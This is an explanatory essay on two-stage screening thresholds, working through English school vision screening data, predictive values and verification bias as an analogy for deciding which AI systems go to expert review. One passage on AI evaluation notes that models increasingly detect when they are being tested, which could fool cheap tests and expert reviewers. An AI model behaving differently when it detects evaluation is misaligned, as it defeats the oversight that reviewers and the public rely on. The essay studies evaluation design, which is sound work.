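# Two-stage screening and referral thresholds: what school vision screening suggests for deciding which AI systems go to expert review

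## How a two-stage screen works

Screening means testing a whole population, most of whom have nothing wrong with them, to find the few who do. When the definitive examination is slow and needs a specialist, a service usually screens in two stages. Staff with short training give everyone a cheap test, the first-stage screen. Only people whose results fall on the wrong side of a fixed cutoff, the referral threshold, go on to expert review. Most industrialised countries look for poor eyesight in young children this way, and researchers have measured how often the cheap test is wrong. People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because few specialists can examine an AI system closely and somebody has to decide which systems they look at.

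In England, children get the cheap test at school, because the eye service would otherwise have to give every child the full examination or wait for parents to act. According to EUSCREEN's *Vision screening by measurement of visual acuity (from age four years)*, guidance from a European project on childhood screening, only an examination with dilating drops would find every long-sighted child. But examining every child would hardly be screening, and most of them would turn out to see perfectly well. Few parents act on their own. According to the College of Optometrists' *Eye tests data shows only 5% of children aged five and under* (2026), about 5% of UK children in that age group had an eye test in 2025.

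### One child's path through the English service

Suppose a girl of four and a half is in her first year at an English primary school. Her local authority commissions vision screening, mainly to find amblyopia ("lazy eye"), reduced vision, usually in one eye, caused by abnormal visual development in childhood. The *Child vision screening service specification* lets the authority either ask parents to opt in or screen every child whose parents do not object. Requiring parents to opt in lowers uptake and risks missing the most disadvantaged children.

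A screener takes the girl to a quiet room, covers one of her eyes and shows her letters from three metres away. She doesn't need to know the alphabet, because she can point to the matching letter on a card. The letters come from the Keeler crowded logMAR test. LogMAR is a scale of visual acuity on which 0.0 is standard adult vision and higher numbers are worse. Someone who scores 0.3 needs letters twice as large as someone at 0.0. "Crowded" refers to the bars printed around each row. EUSCREEN's *Childhood vision screening after the neonatal period* explains that neighbouring shapes make a letter harder for everyone to read, but far harder with an amblyopic eye, so a chart of isolated letters can miss the condition.

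Each line has four letters, each worth 0.025, according to *Child vision screening* (2017), the list of competencies for English screeners. Suppose the girl's right eye reads all four letters on the 0.200 line. That is a pass, so the screener can stop testing that eye. Her left eye reads the whole 0.300 line but only two letters of the next, which makes 0.250. Under the Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Diagnostic Pathway following Child Vision Screening*, a child passes with 0.2 or better in both eyes. A child who scores worse in either eye fails, as does one who cannot complete the test, although some services give that child a second try first. The girl therefore fails because of her left eye, and her parents are notified by letter.

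At the examination that follows, a clinician covers and uncovers each eye to see whether the two point the same way, measures her focusing error after drops have relaxed the focusing muscles, inspects the inside of the eye and tests her acuity again. If all is normal, she goes home. If she needs glasses, she wears them for a while before anyone decides on more treatment, because a clear image alone can gradually strengthen a weak eye. If both eyes reach 0.2 with glasses at the four-month review, the eye service discharges her to a community optometrist. If the left eye still lags, treatment continues, often with a patch or blurring drops for the better eye to make her use the weaker one. The eye service also reports the outcome to the screener, who would otherwise never learn whether the referral was right.

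England's service must be "orthoptist-led". Orthoptists are health professionals who specialise in eye movement, binocular vision and children's visual development. The specification allows the tester to be either a registered orthoptist or a vision screener whose competence a registered orthoptist has confirmed. The UK National Screening Committee's *Childhood vision screening* (2019) includes a response from the College of Optometrists, which wanted the rule to require competent staff without naming a profession. The committee, which advises ministers and the health service, kept its wording. Although screeners' training is short, testing takes skill, and EUSCREEN advises that a tester needs to test many hundreds of children to become fully proficient.

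The threshold is 0.2 because, according to EUSCREEN, smaller deficits have few lifetime consequences, and a stricter threshold would include children with healthy eyes whose acuity is at the low end of normal. On some tests, normal acuity for children over five is 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 would raise referrals, and it is not clear that a child at 0.2 is any worse off than one at 0.1. The choice is also partly a convention. *Childhood vision screening* (Solebo and Rahi, 2019), the evidence review behind the committee's decision, found no internationally agreed acuity at which amblyopia begins; health services abroad have used thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4.

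### Why amblyopia, and why at four or five

Amblyopia suits screening because hardly anyone notices it. Solebo and Rahi report that more than 97% of children with seriously reduced vision in both eyes are found early, through worried parents or routine infant checks. But a child with one weak eye has never known anything else and relies on the good one. The BBC's *Screen children in schools to find lazy eyes early, experts warn* describes a boy in Derbyshire, where schools offer no screening. His father happened to notice at dinner that the boy seemed to be looking past him. The boy was six and a half when he had his first eye test. Patching helped for some months, but his progress tapered off after he turned seven.

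Children are screened at that age partly because treatment works while the visual system is still developing. Clinicians have conventionally put the upper limit for treatment at about seven, according to *Is amblyopia associated with school readiness and cognitive performance during early schooling?*, though researchers are now trying treatments on teenagers. Starting treatment before four doesn't improve final vision, and many three-year-olds with healthy but immature sight would fail the chart test. Waiting beyond five risks worse results for children with severe amblyopia. English children also start school at four or five, so screeners can reach nearly all of them there.

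A missed case usually does little harm until something happens to the good eye. Six-year-olds with persistent amblyopia can expect to spend the last 15 months of their lives, on average, with impaired vision in both eyes, compared with 8 months for other children, according to *The cost-effectiveness of different visual acuity screening strategies in three European countries*. This harm is real but modest and distant, which affects how many false alarms a service should tolerate to avoid it.

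The evidence for the whole programme is limited. The UK National Screening Committee's *Vision defects* page still gives August 2019 as the date of the last review, with the next one estimated for 2022 to 2023. In the 2019 review, Solebo and Rahi tested the programme against four of the committee's criteria, which covered the long-term impact of amblyopia and the harms, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of screening. The programme met none of them, mostly because there were too few good studies. The committee changed nothing and kept the matter under review. Not every child in England gets the test. A British and Irish Orthoptic Society survey published in September 2024 found that, of the 138 local authorities with known arrangements, 57% followed the national guidelines and 10% offered no screening. Local authorities can make this choice because the programme is not mandatory, as a health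 minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament (Kinnock, 2026, *Eyesight*).

### Ten thousand children

Researchers measure how well a screen works by comparing its results with a reference standard, an examination whose results they treat as correct. For vision screening, the reference standard is normally a full specialist eye examination. Researchers also have to define the target condition, the exact problem the screen is meant to find.

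Suppose 10,000 children take the letter test and 500 of them have amblyopia. The base rate, the share of everyone screened who have the target condition, is then 5%, the top of the 2% to 5% range that Solebo and Rahi give. Suppose also that the screen has a sensitivity of 0.70, meaning it refers 70% of children with amblyopia, and a specificity of 0.96, meaning it passes 96% of children without it. These are round figures for illustration, though the sensitivity is close to the 70.4% that *Binocular Vision Anomalies in Scotland at Age 3.5–5.5 Years* cites from a study of 294 children under the UK protocol. The right-hand column shows the same screen in a population where amblyopia is one-tenth as common.

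| Out of 10,000 children | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Have amblyopia | 500 | 50 |
| – referred (cases found) | 350 | 35 |
| – passed (missed cases) | 150 | 15 |
| Do not have amblyopia | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| – referred (false referrals) | 380 | 398 |
| – passed (correctly) | 9,120 | 9,552 |
| All referrals | 730 | 433 |
| Positive predictive value | 48% | 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.4% | 99.8% |

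The screen is meant to reduce the number of children the eye service examines, and in the first column that number falls from 10,000 to 730. Of the children examined, 350 have amblyopia and 380 do not. The screen misses another 150 children who have it.

Parents of a referred child need the positive predictive value, rather than sensitivity or specificity. It is the share of referred children who have the condition, here 350 out of 730, or 48%. Parents of a child who passed need the negative predictive value, which is the share of passed children who don't have the condition. Here that is 9,120 out of 9,270, or 98.4%.

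At a base rate of 0.5% the positive predictive value drops to 8%. The chart is the same and the screeners are no worse. False referrals hardly change in number (398 against 380) because nearly everyone is free of amblyopia in both populations, while the cases available to find have fallen by nine tenths. In symbols, with *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *p* for the base rate:

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

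The same sum is easier to do in odds. A referral multiplies the odds that a child has amblyopia by *s* / (1 − *c*), here 0.70 / 0.04, or 17.5. Starting odds of 1 to 19 become 17.5 to 19, which is nearly even. Starting odds of 1 to 199 become 17.5 to 199, and most referrals are wrong. With this screen, referrals are right more often than not only where the base rate exceeds about 5.4%. To get back to 48% at a base rate of 0.5%, the specificity would have to rise from 96% to about 99.6%. (All this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay put when the base rate changes. They may not, for instance if the rarer cases are also milder.)

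The negative predictive value is easy to misread when a condition is rare. It rises to 99.8% in the right-hand column, but passing every child without testing would give 99.5%, and the screen still misses three cases in ten.

The positive predictive value also depends on what counts as a case. The girl who scored 0.250 may have amblyopia or may simply need glasses, and her score doesn't show which. Before any screening, about 3% of children have amblyopia, while up to 16% have a significant refractive error (a focusing problem), according to *Scope and costs of autorefraction and photoscreening for childhood amblyopia*. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be 35% for amblyopia and 77% for refractive error. In practice they would change too, but two programmes can still report very different shares of "correct" referrals mainly because they count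 different things as correct. The choice of what to count is also disputed, and *Binocular Vision Anomalies in Scotland* criticises the UK programme for aiming at amblyopia alone.

### Two chances to miss a case

After a referral, the specialist still has to make the diagnosis. Suppose the specialist recognises 90% of the amblyopia cases they see. Of the 350 affected children whom the screener refers, the specialist diagnoses 315, which is 63% of the original 500 (0.70 × 0.90). The specialist never sees the other 150, so cannot diagnose them. Two tests in series can never find a larger share of cases than the less sensitive test would alone. If the specialist examined all 10,000 children, they would diagnose 450 cases, so screening first results in 135 fewer diagnoses and 9,270 fewer specialist examinations.

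The second stage removes most false referrals. If the specialist wrongly diagnoses 5% of the 380 unaffected children, 19 get a diagnosis they should not have, and 94% of all diagnoses are correct. The programme also misses cases when families do not attend the specialist appointment. In the one UK study in Solebo and Rahi's review, 79% of referred children attended the eye service. At that attendance rate, the programme would find just under half of all cases.

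The 63% figure is correct only if the two stages miss cases independently, meaning that the children the chart wrongly passes are no harder for the specialist to recognise than any others. That is doubtful wherever some cases are harder to recognise than others. If the misses overlap as much as possible, all 50 children the specialist would overlook are among the 150 the chart has already passed. The specialist then recognises all 350 cases referred, and the programme finds 70% of cases instead of 63%.

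Shared misses therefore raise the total, but they make the screen harder to check or repair. If the service sends the passed children to the specialist after all, it recovers 100 of the 150 missed cases, compared with 135 if the misses were independent. If researchers use the specialist as their reference standard, they record as healthy the 50 children whom both stages miss. They then count 450 cases in the population, of which the screen referred 350, and report a sensitivity of 78% when the true figure is 70%. They cannot detect this overestimate from the data.

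### Expert review of an AI system

For an AI system, expert review means that specialists spend days or weeks finding out what the system can do, whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attack, and whether the developer's safety argument is sound. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the last of these for the developer Anthropic. Its reviewers read non-public material alongside a published argument that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low, and judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. For METR's progress report of June 2026, assessors used company information, six benchmarks (standard test sets) and eight open-ended tasks. Such reviews can be inconclusive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.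 Expert review is also scarce. Testers in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described getting days instead of weeks before a release, often over one shared, usage-capped connection. Large tests need increasingly expensive computing, developers grant access voluntarily, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which could fool both a cheap test and an expert. If reviewers cannot examine every system, can a cheap first test choose the ones they see, and can the arithmetic used to ration eye examinations help set the threshold for referral?

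## Orthoptists and school nurses in two neighbouring English services

The sensitivity and specificity in the example of 10,000 children depend on the letter chart, on who does the testing and on what happens after a doubtful result, so anyone who wants to reuse the arithmetic needs to know how much they can vary. Horwood, Lysons and colleagues (2021), in *Costs and effectiveness of two models of school-entry visual acuity screening*, audited two neighbouring services in southern England for the school year 2018–19. Both services tested four- and five-year-olds with the same logMAR chart, passed those who scored 0.2 or better in each eye, and sent most of the others to the same hospital team. The target condition was reduced vision, meaning acuity worse than 0.2 in either eye from any cause.

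In one area, five orthoptists travelled between schools to test children's vision. They saw 60 to 70 children in a session, and each tested more than 1,000 a year. In the other area, school nurses tested vision as part of a general health check. Each nurse covered a few schools and so tested far fewer children. Orthoptists did not train or supervise the nurses, although the UK National Screening Committee recommends that they do both.

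| | Orthoptists | School nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Children screened | 5,706 | 5,630 |
| Referred to hospital | 199 (3.5%) | 215 (3.8%) |
| Followed to a diagnosis | 151 | 173 |
| Reduced vision confirmed | 138 | 83 |
| False referrals | 13 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 91% | 48% |
| Amblyopia after first glasses | 36 | 25 |
| Hospital cost of false referrals | £910 | £6,300 |
| Cost per child found with reduced vision | £195 | £286 |

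The two services referred children at similar rates, but at the hospital, nine in ten of the orthoptists' referrals had reduced vision, compared with fewer than half of the nurses'.

The paper counts 73 false referrals by the nurses in its text but 90 in its results table. The first count gives the abstract's positive predictive value of 53%, while the second gives 48% and the £6,300. Most of the difference comes from 14 children who scored between 0.125 and 0.2 at the hospital. The clinic attributed their scores to immaturity or poor cooperation, monitored them for a while and discharged them without treatment. A child who scores 0.2 or better does not have the target condition, so 90 is the better count, and the table above and the sums below use it.

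No diagnosis was reached for 48 of the orthoptists' 199 referrals and 42 of the nurses' 215, too few to reverse the result. Even if all 48 children had normal sight and all 42 had reduced vision, 69% of the orthoptists' referrals would have been correct, compared with 58% of the nurses'.

Both services do much worse if only amblyopia counts as a correct referral. Most of the children with reduced vision only needed glasses, and after six to eight weeks of wearing them, only 36 of the 138 in the orthoptists' service still had amblyopia. By that measure, 24% of the orthoptists' diagnosed referrals and 14% of the nurses' were correct.

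### What the errors cost

A screening test cost £4.21 per child, and a hospital appointment cost £70. The nurses' false referrals therefore cost the hospital £5,390 more than the orthoptists' did, which is less than £1 for each child the nurses screened.

The gap in the cost of finding a child is wider. Horwood and colleagues put it at £195 against £286 for a child with reduced vision, and £683 against £948 for a child with amblyopia. These figures appear to include only the cost of the screening, divided by the number of children found. The £195 also seems to be based on the 126 children who got glasses, not the 138 with reduced vision. If we count all 138 and add one £70 appointment for every child the hospital saw, the cost per child with reduced vision becomes roughly £250 against £430. Even those figures are partly a guess, because nobody could separate the cost of the nurses' eye test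 from the rest of the health check. Horwood and colleagues assumed it matched the cost of the orthoptists' test because both groups were on similar pay.

Horwood, Heijnsdijk and colleagues (2023), in *A population-level post-screening treatment cost framework to help inform vision screening choices*, returned to the same two services and put the cost of care after referral at £68,067 for the orthoptists' referrals and £64,080 for the nurses'. They call the nurses' apparent saving "somewhat misleading", because the nurses had probably missed children, whose treatment would not be included in the total.

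The 2023 paper also modelled a first test that needs much less skill. In photoscreening, an automated device estimates a child's focusing error, so the child doesn't have to read anything. If a service photoscreened 6,000 two-year-olds and referred 18% of them, a mid-range figure from published studies, care after referral would cost about £505,000. That is more than seven times the orthoptists' figure, because far more children would enter the clinic and each would stay longer. Photoscreening would also miss some children. In the 2021 audit, 20 of the orthoptists' 138 confirmed cases and 15 of the nurses' 83 had focusing errors too small to meet the usual American criteria for referral from photoscreening.

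### Testing borderline children twice

If a child narrowly failed the orthoptist's test, scoring between 0.225 and 0.3, or if the orthoptist doubted the result, the child had another test at school the following term instead of a referral. The nurses did not have this option and referred every child who failed, either to the hospital or, if the deficit was mild, to a local optician.

A narrow fail is weak evidence of poor sight. A score of 0.225 is one letter short of a pass, and 0.3 is four letters short. *The repeatability of best corrected acuity in normal and amblyopic children* (Chen) reports that when the same examiner tested children aged 4 to 12 twice in one session, the 95% limits for the difference between the two scores were 0.18 either way, or about seven letters. Ordinary children of screening age also score close to the threshold. *The Effect of Test Method on Visual Acuity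 in School Children* (Lewis, Codina and Griffiths, 2022) reports a median of 0.17 among 34 children tested at four and five. A healthy child who is shy, bored, or tired by the time the second eye is tested can easily fail.

In the orthoptists' area, 202 children passed on the second test. If the orthoptists had referred them after the first test, they would have made about 401 referrals instead of 199. If all 202 had then gone to the hospital and been found to have normal sight, 138 of 353 diagnosed referrals would have been correct, or 39% instead of 91%. If a quarter of the 202 had stayed away, the same share as among the families who were referred, the figure would have been 45%. In both cases, the orthoptists' referrals would have been correct no more often than the nurses'.

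In terms of specificity, the first test alone passed about 96% of children with normal sight, the same figure as in the example of 10,000 children. With the second test it was 99.8%. (Both sums treat all 202 as first-time fails, though a few may have been children whose result the orthoptist merely distrusted.)

The retest was also cheap. Sending 202 more children to the hospital would have cost £14,140. Testing them again at school cost about £850, if a second test costs the same as a first. The saving depends on orthoptists seeing several children on one return visit, which they can often do. EUSCREEN points out that a special trip to retest one child may not be worthwhile. At these prices, a trip saves money if it costs less than £70 for each child who then passes. EUSCREEN also suggests trying again later the same day, but says there is no point in retesting a child who has clearly said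 that they can't see the letters.

But a child with poor sight can also pass the second time by chance. The hospital did not examine the 202 children who passed the second time, and the audit counts them as healthy. If one in ten had reduced vision, the orthoptists missed another 20 children, and their sensitivity was about 86% instead of the 98% in the paper.

Other services that retest report a similar gain in correct referrals. The British and Irish Orthoptic Society's *BIOS Vision Screening Audit* for 2017–18 found that an average of 90% of referrals were correct at sites that retested borderline fails, compared with 71% at sites that did not. But only 28 of 204 heads of service replied, and the society wanted further analysis before drawing conclusions. England's *Child vision screening service specification* has no rule for retesting children who complete the test and narrowly fail.

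### How many children the nurses missed

Horwood and colleagues estimate the nurses' sensitivity at 89%, which assumes that they found 83 of 93 affected children and missed about ten. To count the missed children, the researchers asked every orthoptist in the county how many children from that school year were later found to have poor vision that screening should have caught. Such counts tend to be too low, because a child with one weak eye seldom complains.

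The orthoptists' results can be used to check the nurses' sensitivity. The orthoptists found 138 children with reduced vision and estimated that they had missed three, which makes 141 of 5,706, or 2.5%. If reduced vision was equally common in the nurses' area, about 139 of their 5,630 children had it. The hospital confirmed 83, which would put the nurses' sensitivity nearer 60%, with about 56 children missed instead of ten. The authors make the same comparison and conclude that the nurses probably missed many children, which is hard to reconcile with their figure of 89%.

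The 60% sensitivity could be too low, because the nurses sent some children with mild deficits to opticians and nobody traced them. The authors estimated from the orthoptists' results that this group made up about 0.65% of those screened, or some 37 children. If all 37 had reduced vision, the nurses picked out 120 of 139 cases, or 86%. This is an upper limit, because mild fails are the most likely to be false. If referrals to opticians were correct as often as referrals to the hospital, the sensitivity was about 72%. Incomplete follow-up makes little difference. Assuming that the children who never attended were like those who did, in both areas, lowers the 60% only to 57%.

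This comparison assumes that the two areas have the same base rate, which could be wrong. At the 15 sites with complete figures in the society's 2017–18 audit, 10.7% of children failed the test, about three times the referral rate in either of these services. Some of that difference comes from different tests and pass marks, but some may come from differences between the children. The orthoptists also left out 133 children who already had glasses, and the audit has no matching number for the nurses. If more parents in the nurses' area had already taken their children to an optician, the nurses had fewer undetected cases to find.

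The evidence is weaker still for amblyopia, the condition that matters most. The nurses referred 25 children with amblyopia and the orthoptists referred 36. If the screeners were equally good and amblyopia equally common in both services, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five, but would almost never produce one as large as 83 against 138. None of the children who went to opticians came back to the hospital for patching, which suggests few of them had serious amblyopia.

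### Training, practice, retesting and feedback

Horwood and colleagues credit the orthoptists' results to training and experience, the chance to retest, and routinely checking outcomes and reporting them to the screeners. Only the effect of the retest can be calculated from the audit, and it is large enough to account for the whole gap in correct referrals.

The retest cannot explain the gap in children found, because it only takes referrals away. The testers' skill is a likelier reason. The orthoptists failed about 7% of children at the first attempt, while the nurses failed about 4.5%, even with the estimated optician referrals included. EUSCREEN warns that a child who can't see the letters will naturally try to peep round the cover with the good eye. A tester who doesn't notice will pass a child with a weak eye. The orthoptists could also be stricter, since a doubtful fail led to a second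 test and not straight to a hospital visit. Both explanations are guesses, because the authors had only the records and did not watch anyone test.

National audits suggest that screeners' training may affect how often their referrals are correct. *BIOS Screening Audit report 2015-2016* (Griffiths, Carlton and Mazzone, 2017) found that 79% of orthoptists' referrals were correct, compared with 66% for screeners trained by orthoptists and 41% for other screeners. The British and Irish Orthoptic Society's *BIOS Screening Audit report 2016-2017* found the same order, with 89% for orthoptists, 81% or 71% for screeners they had trained, depending on the training package, and 59% for other screeners. But the 59% figure is based on only 126 children, services chose whether to submit data, and they recorded correct referrals in different ways. The society drew no firm conclusion about training. The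 percentages also exclude cases that screening missed.

The two areas in the Horwood audit also differed in their populations and waiting times. The nurses' area was largely affluent, with one town where many families were South Asian or disadvantaged, while in the orthoptists' area such families were more spread out. Children referred by nurses waited nine weeks on average for a diagnosis, compared with six for those referred by orthoptists, so their eyesight had a little longer to mature. All four authors worked in a hospital orthoptic department, and orthoptists managed the clinic that decided whose referrals were right. None of this looks big enough to explain the gap between 91% and 48%. But the orthoptists had better training, more practice, a retest and feedback, and the nurses had none of these, so we can't tell from the audit how much each one contributed. Researchers would need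 to have different kinds of screener test the same children to find out.

Feedback is the hardest of the four to judge. The orthoptists could open the hospital records of children they had screened, and over the years they changed their routine in response to what they learned. For example, they began to visit schools with many disadvantaged or non-English-speaking children later in the year, when the children were more used to school. The nurses worked for the local authority. Data-protection rules made it difficult to share records, and the hospital sent back only basic facts about the outcome of a referral. Limited feedback is common elsewhere in eye care. *The quality, accuracy and appropriateness of UK optometric age‐related macular degeneration referrals* cites a study in which hospitals replied to 2.6% of opticians' referrals, and notes that few researchers have tested whether better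 feedback improves referrals. England's *Child vision screening standards* (2023) set targets for how many children are offered a test and complete it, and for how quickly letters and referrals go out, but not for the share of referrals that prove right.

Feedback about referrals alone could do harm. A screener who hears only about false referrals can improve that record by referring fewer children, and will not hear about the cases missed as a result. The orthoptists had a partial safeguard, because when a child turned up late with poor vision, they could look up whether that child had passed their test. No one in either area examined a sample of the children who had passed.

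## Examining the children who passed

In *Visual Profile of Children who Passed or Failed*, McCullough and Saunders (2019) gave every child the full examination, including the children who had passed. They tested 294 first-year children at 14 primary schools in Northern Ireland, using the crowded letter chart and the UK pass mark of 0.2 in each eye. Then they covered and uncovered each child's eyes to look for a squint, where the two eyes don't point the same way. After using drops to relax the focusing muscles, they measured each eye's focusing error with an automatic instrument.

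The target condition was a squint, a significant refractive error, or both. Long sight counted as significant from 4 dioptres (the unit of lens strength) and short sight from 0.5. Astigmatism, in which the eye focuses unevenly, counted from 1.5 dioptres, as did a difference between the two eyes. The 284 children who completed every test divided like this:

| | Squint or significant refractive error | Neither | All |
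|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the letter test | 38 | 41 | 79 |
| Passed the letter test | 16 | 189 | 205 |
| All | 54 | 230 | 284 |

The letter test caught 38 of the 54 affected children, a sensitivity of 70.4%, and passed 189 of the 230 others, a specificity of 82.2%. Just under half of the children who failed had the target condition, as did one in 13 of those who passed. The sensitivity is uncertain because only 54 children were affected, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 81%.

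Thirteen of the 16 missed children were long-sighted, by 4 to 8 dioptres. Young children can often overcome long sight by working their focusing muscles harder, so they can read distant letters well. McCullough and Saunders think the missed children are unlikely to need treatment for amblyopia, because their acuity was normal for their age. The researchers would still like these children to be identified, because others have linked that much long sight to poorer early literacy.

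The 41 children who failed without either problem had a median score of 0.25, two letters short of a pass. Their median age was 5.1 years, compared with 5.3 for the healthy children who passed. The orthoptists in southern England would have tested most such children again the following term. McCullough and Saunders tested once, so their specificity is for a single test.

### How far the figures apply to an ordinary service

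Only 36% of the children took part. Parents who already suspected a problem may have been more willing to agree, which would help explain why 19% of the participants had the target condition. If an ordinary service had the same sensitivity and specificity but a lower base rate, a larger share of its referrals would be false.

Children who wore glasses took the test without them. A school service gains little by finding these children, because an optician already looks after them. The orthoptists in southern England did not screen them. In the Northern Irish study, 29 of the affected children had a problem that nobody had diagnosed before, and they are closer to the group that a screening service exists to find. The letter test detected 16 of the 29, or 55%, though the group is so small that the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 72%.

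McCullough and Saunders, optometrists with long experience of testing children, did the testing themselves. They failed 28% of the children, while UK services in 2015–16 failed 12% on average. Parents of 77 children also reported the result of the ordinary school test, which matched the optometrists' result for 91% of these children. When the results differed, the school test had usually passed a child whom the optometrists failed. Ordinary screeners may therefore make fewer false referrals and miss more children than the study suggests.

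The threshold for significant long sight was also a choice. McCullough and Saunders took 4 dioptres from the Royal College of Ophthalmologists' advice on when to prescribe glasses. If they had used 2 dioptres, with the same children and the same scores, false referrals among the 79 failures would have fallen from 41 to 23 and the positive predictive value would have risen from 48% to 71%. The lower threshold would also have turned some of the 189 correct passes into missed cases, though McCullough and Saunders don't report how many.

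### Reduced vision or its causes

Horwood and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 97.9% and a specificity of 99.8% for the orthoptists in southern England, who used a similar letter chart and the same pass mark. Much of the difference arises because Horwood and colleagues were looking for reduced vision from any cause, while McCullough and Saunders were looking for the usual causes, even if these had not yet reduced the child's vision.

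A child with 5 dioptres of long sight who reads the 0.2 line with each eye is a correct pass in the English audit but a missed case in the Northern Irish study. A child with healthy but immature eyes who can manage only 0.25 is a correct referral in England but a false one in Northern Ireland. All 16 of the missed children in Northern Ireland scored 0.2 or better, so none of them would count as missed under the English definition unless the score was wrong.

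It is easier for a letter chart screen to match the reference standard when the target condition is a poor score on a letter chart, because both then measure the same thing and disagree only when one of the measurements is off. If the reference standard is a different kind of examination, the screen can also be wrong about children whose acuity it measured accurately.

According to *Scope and costs of autorefraction and photoscreening for childhood amblyopia*, a programme can look for reduced acuity, for the focusing errors that put a child at risk, or for both, so neither definition is the correct one. Pentland and Conway (2024) give another target in *Prevalence of presenting bilateral visual impairment associated with refractive error*, writing that the primary objective of any vision screening programme is to find amblyopia. McCullough and Saunders did not measure amblyopia, which would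 have meant giving children glasses and testing their acuity again weeks later. The sensitivity of 0.70 in the example of 10,000 children may therefore be an underestimate for amblyopia. An amblyopic eye reads badly by definition, so a letter chart should find it more easily than it finds long sight.

But a screen can have low sensitivity even when reduced acuity is the target. *Sensitivity and Specificity of Preschool Vision Screening in Iran* compares health workers' tests of about 4,000 schoolchildren in eight cities with optometrists' tests of the same children, including those who had passed. The target condition was an acuity of 0.2 or worse on the logMAR scale in at least one eye. The health workers' specificity was 93%, but their sensitivity was only 38%, so they missed about six cases in ten. They may have been less skilled than the English orthoptists. Another possible reason is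 that the Iranian definition counted a score of exactly 0.2 as a case, which puts more children close to the threshold. Researchers who examined only the children who failed could not have discovered how many cases the health workers missed.

### What happens when nobody examines the passes

In the English audit, the hospital examined only referred children, and the 97.9% figure relies on the orthoptists' own estimate that three cases were missed. Such an audit is open to verification bias, the error in estimated accuracy that arises when mainly those who fail the screen get the reference examination.

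The Northern Irish study shows how large the error can be. If McCullough and Saunders had examined only the 79 children who failed, they would have found the same 38 cases and 41 false referrals. But they would not have known about the 16 missed children until some of them turned up at a clinic with poor sight. Their calculated sensitivity would have depended on how many did.

| Missed children who later come to light | Cases on record | Apparent sensitivity |
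|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 54 | 70% |
| 8 | 46 | 83% |
| 1 | 39 | 97% |
| None | 38 | 100% |

The bottom rows are the realistic ones. Of the 29 children with an undiagnosed problem, 26 had parents who weren't worried about their eyes, and 28 had not had an eye examination in the past year. A service that waits for parents to notice problems will learn about very few of the children it missed, and its sensitivity will appear higher the fewer it learns about.

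Specificity is distorted much less if the researchers assume that all the other children who passed are healthy. If they recorded one missed child, they would wrongly count 15 affected children among 245 healthy ones and report a specificity of 83% instead of 82%.

Researchers who leave unexamined people out of the calculation also get specificity badly wrong. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analyze the records of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 went on to angiography, an invasive test that shows whether an artery has narrowed. Among those 471, the scan had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%. Correcting for the patients who did not have angiography changed the sensitivity to 81.9% and the specificity to 59.2%.

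The predictive values did not change. The positive predictive value is calculated only from people who failed the screen, so it does not depend on how many of those who passed were examined. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that predictive values also go wrong if doctors use other information about the patient to choose whom to examine. Still, a service can work out its positive predictive value from the referrals it already has, which may be why audits report it much more often than sensitivity.

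### Examining a sample of the passes

A service can estimate its misses without examining everyone. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard method in 1983. The service examines the children who failed and a random sample of those who passed, then scales up what it finds in each group to the size of the whole group. If *F* children failed and *P* passed, and the examination finds the target condition in a share *a* of the failures and a share *b* of the sampled passes, then:

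corrected sensitivity = *Fa* / (*Fa* + *Pb*)

McCullough and Saunders could have estimated sensitivity correctly with 155 fewer examinations by examining only 50 of the 205 children who passed. They could have expected to find about four cases in that sample, or 8%. Applying that rate to all 205 children gives 16.4 missed cases and a sensitivity of 38 out of 54.4, or 70%.

They could also have been unlucky. A random sample of 50 could easily contain two cases or six, which would put the sensitivity at 82% or 61%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how much a single patient can change the corrected sensitivity. In their invented example, 400 people have a normal scan and 40 of them have a biopsy anyway. If the biopsies find five cancers, the corrected sensitivity is 57%. It is 77% with two cancers,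 87% with one, and 100% with none. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that recorded no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

The correction also works only if the children who passed and were examined are similar to those who passed and weren't. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore repeats the advice to choose the sample at random. If worried parents decide which children come back, the sample will probably contain too many cases, and the screen will look worse than it is.

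Finding no missed cases in a sample of children who passed does not rule them out among the rest. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues remind surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if something has not happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If a service examines 100 children who passed and finds no missed cases, up to 3% of all its passes could still be missed cases.

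Whether 3% matters depends on how many children passed and how many cases the screen found. In Northern Ireland, 205 children passed, and 3% of them is about six, so the sensitivity would still be 86% or better. In the orthoptists' service in southern England, about 5,500 children passed. Three per cent of them is 165, which is more than the 138 cases the orthoptists found, so the sensitivity could be as low as 46%. To show that it was at least 90%, the service would have to examine about 1,100 children who had passed and find no cases. At £70 an appointment, that would cost roughly £75,000, about three times the cost of the orthoptists' screening.

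The service could save money by examining doubtful passes more often than clear ones. It could recall all 202 children who passed only at the second attempt, for about £14,000, and add a small random sample of the rest. If it knows each child's chance of selection, it can correct for the unequal sampling by giving more weight to the children who were less likely to be picked. Arifin and Yusof describe a correction of this kind. Focusing on doubtful passes would suit a service looking for reduced vision, since a child who barely passed is more likely to see poorly. It would help less with refractive error. One of the missed children in Northern Ireland had a significant difference between the two eyes but passed comfortably with both, scoring 0.05 with one and 0.15 with the other.

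Auditors of AI systems have another way to count misses, because they can plant flaws on purpose and see how many an audit finds.

### Referring a child who fails either of two tests

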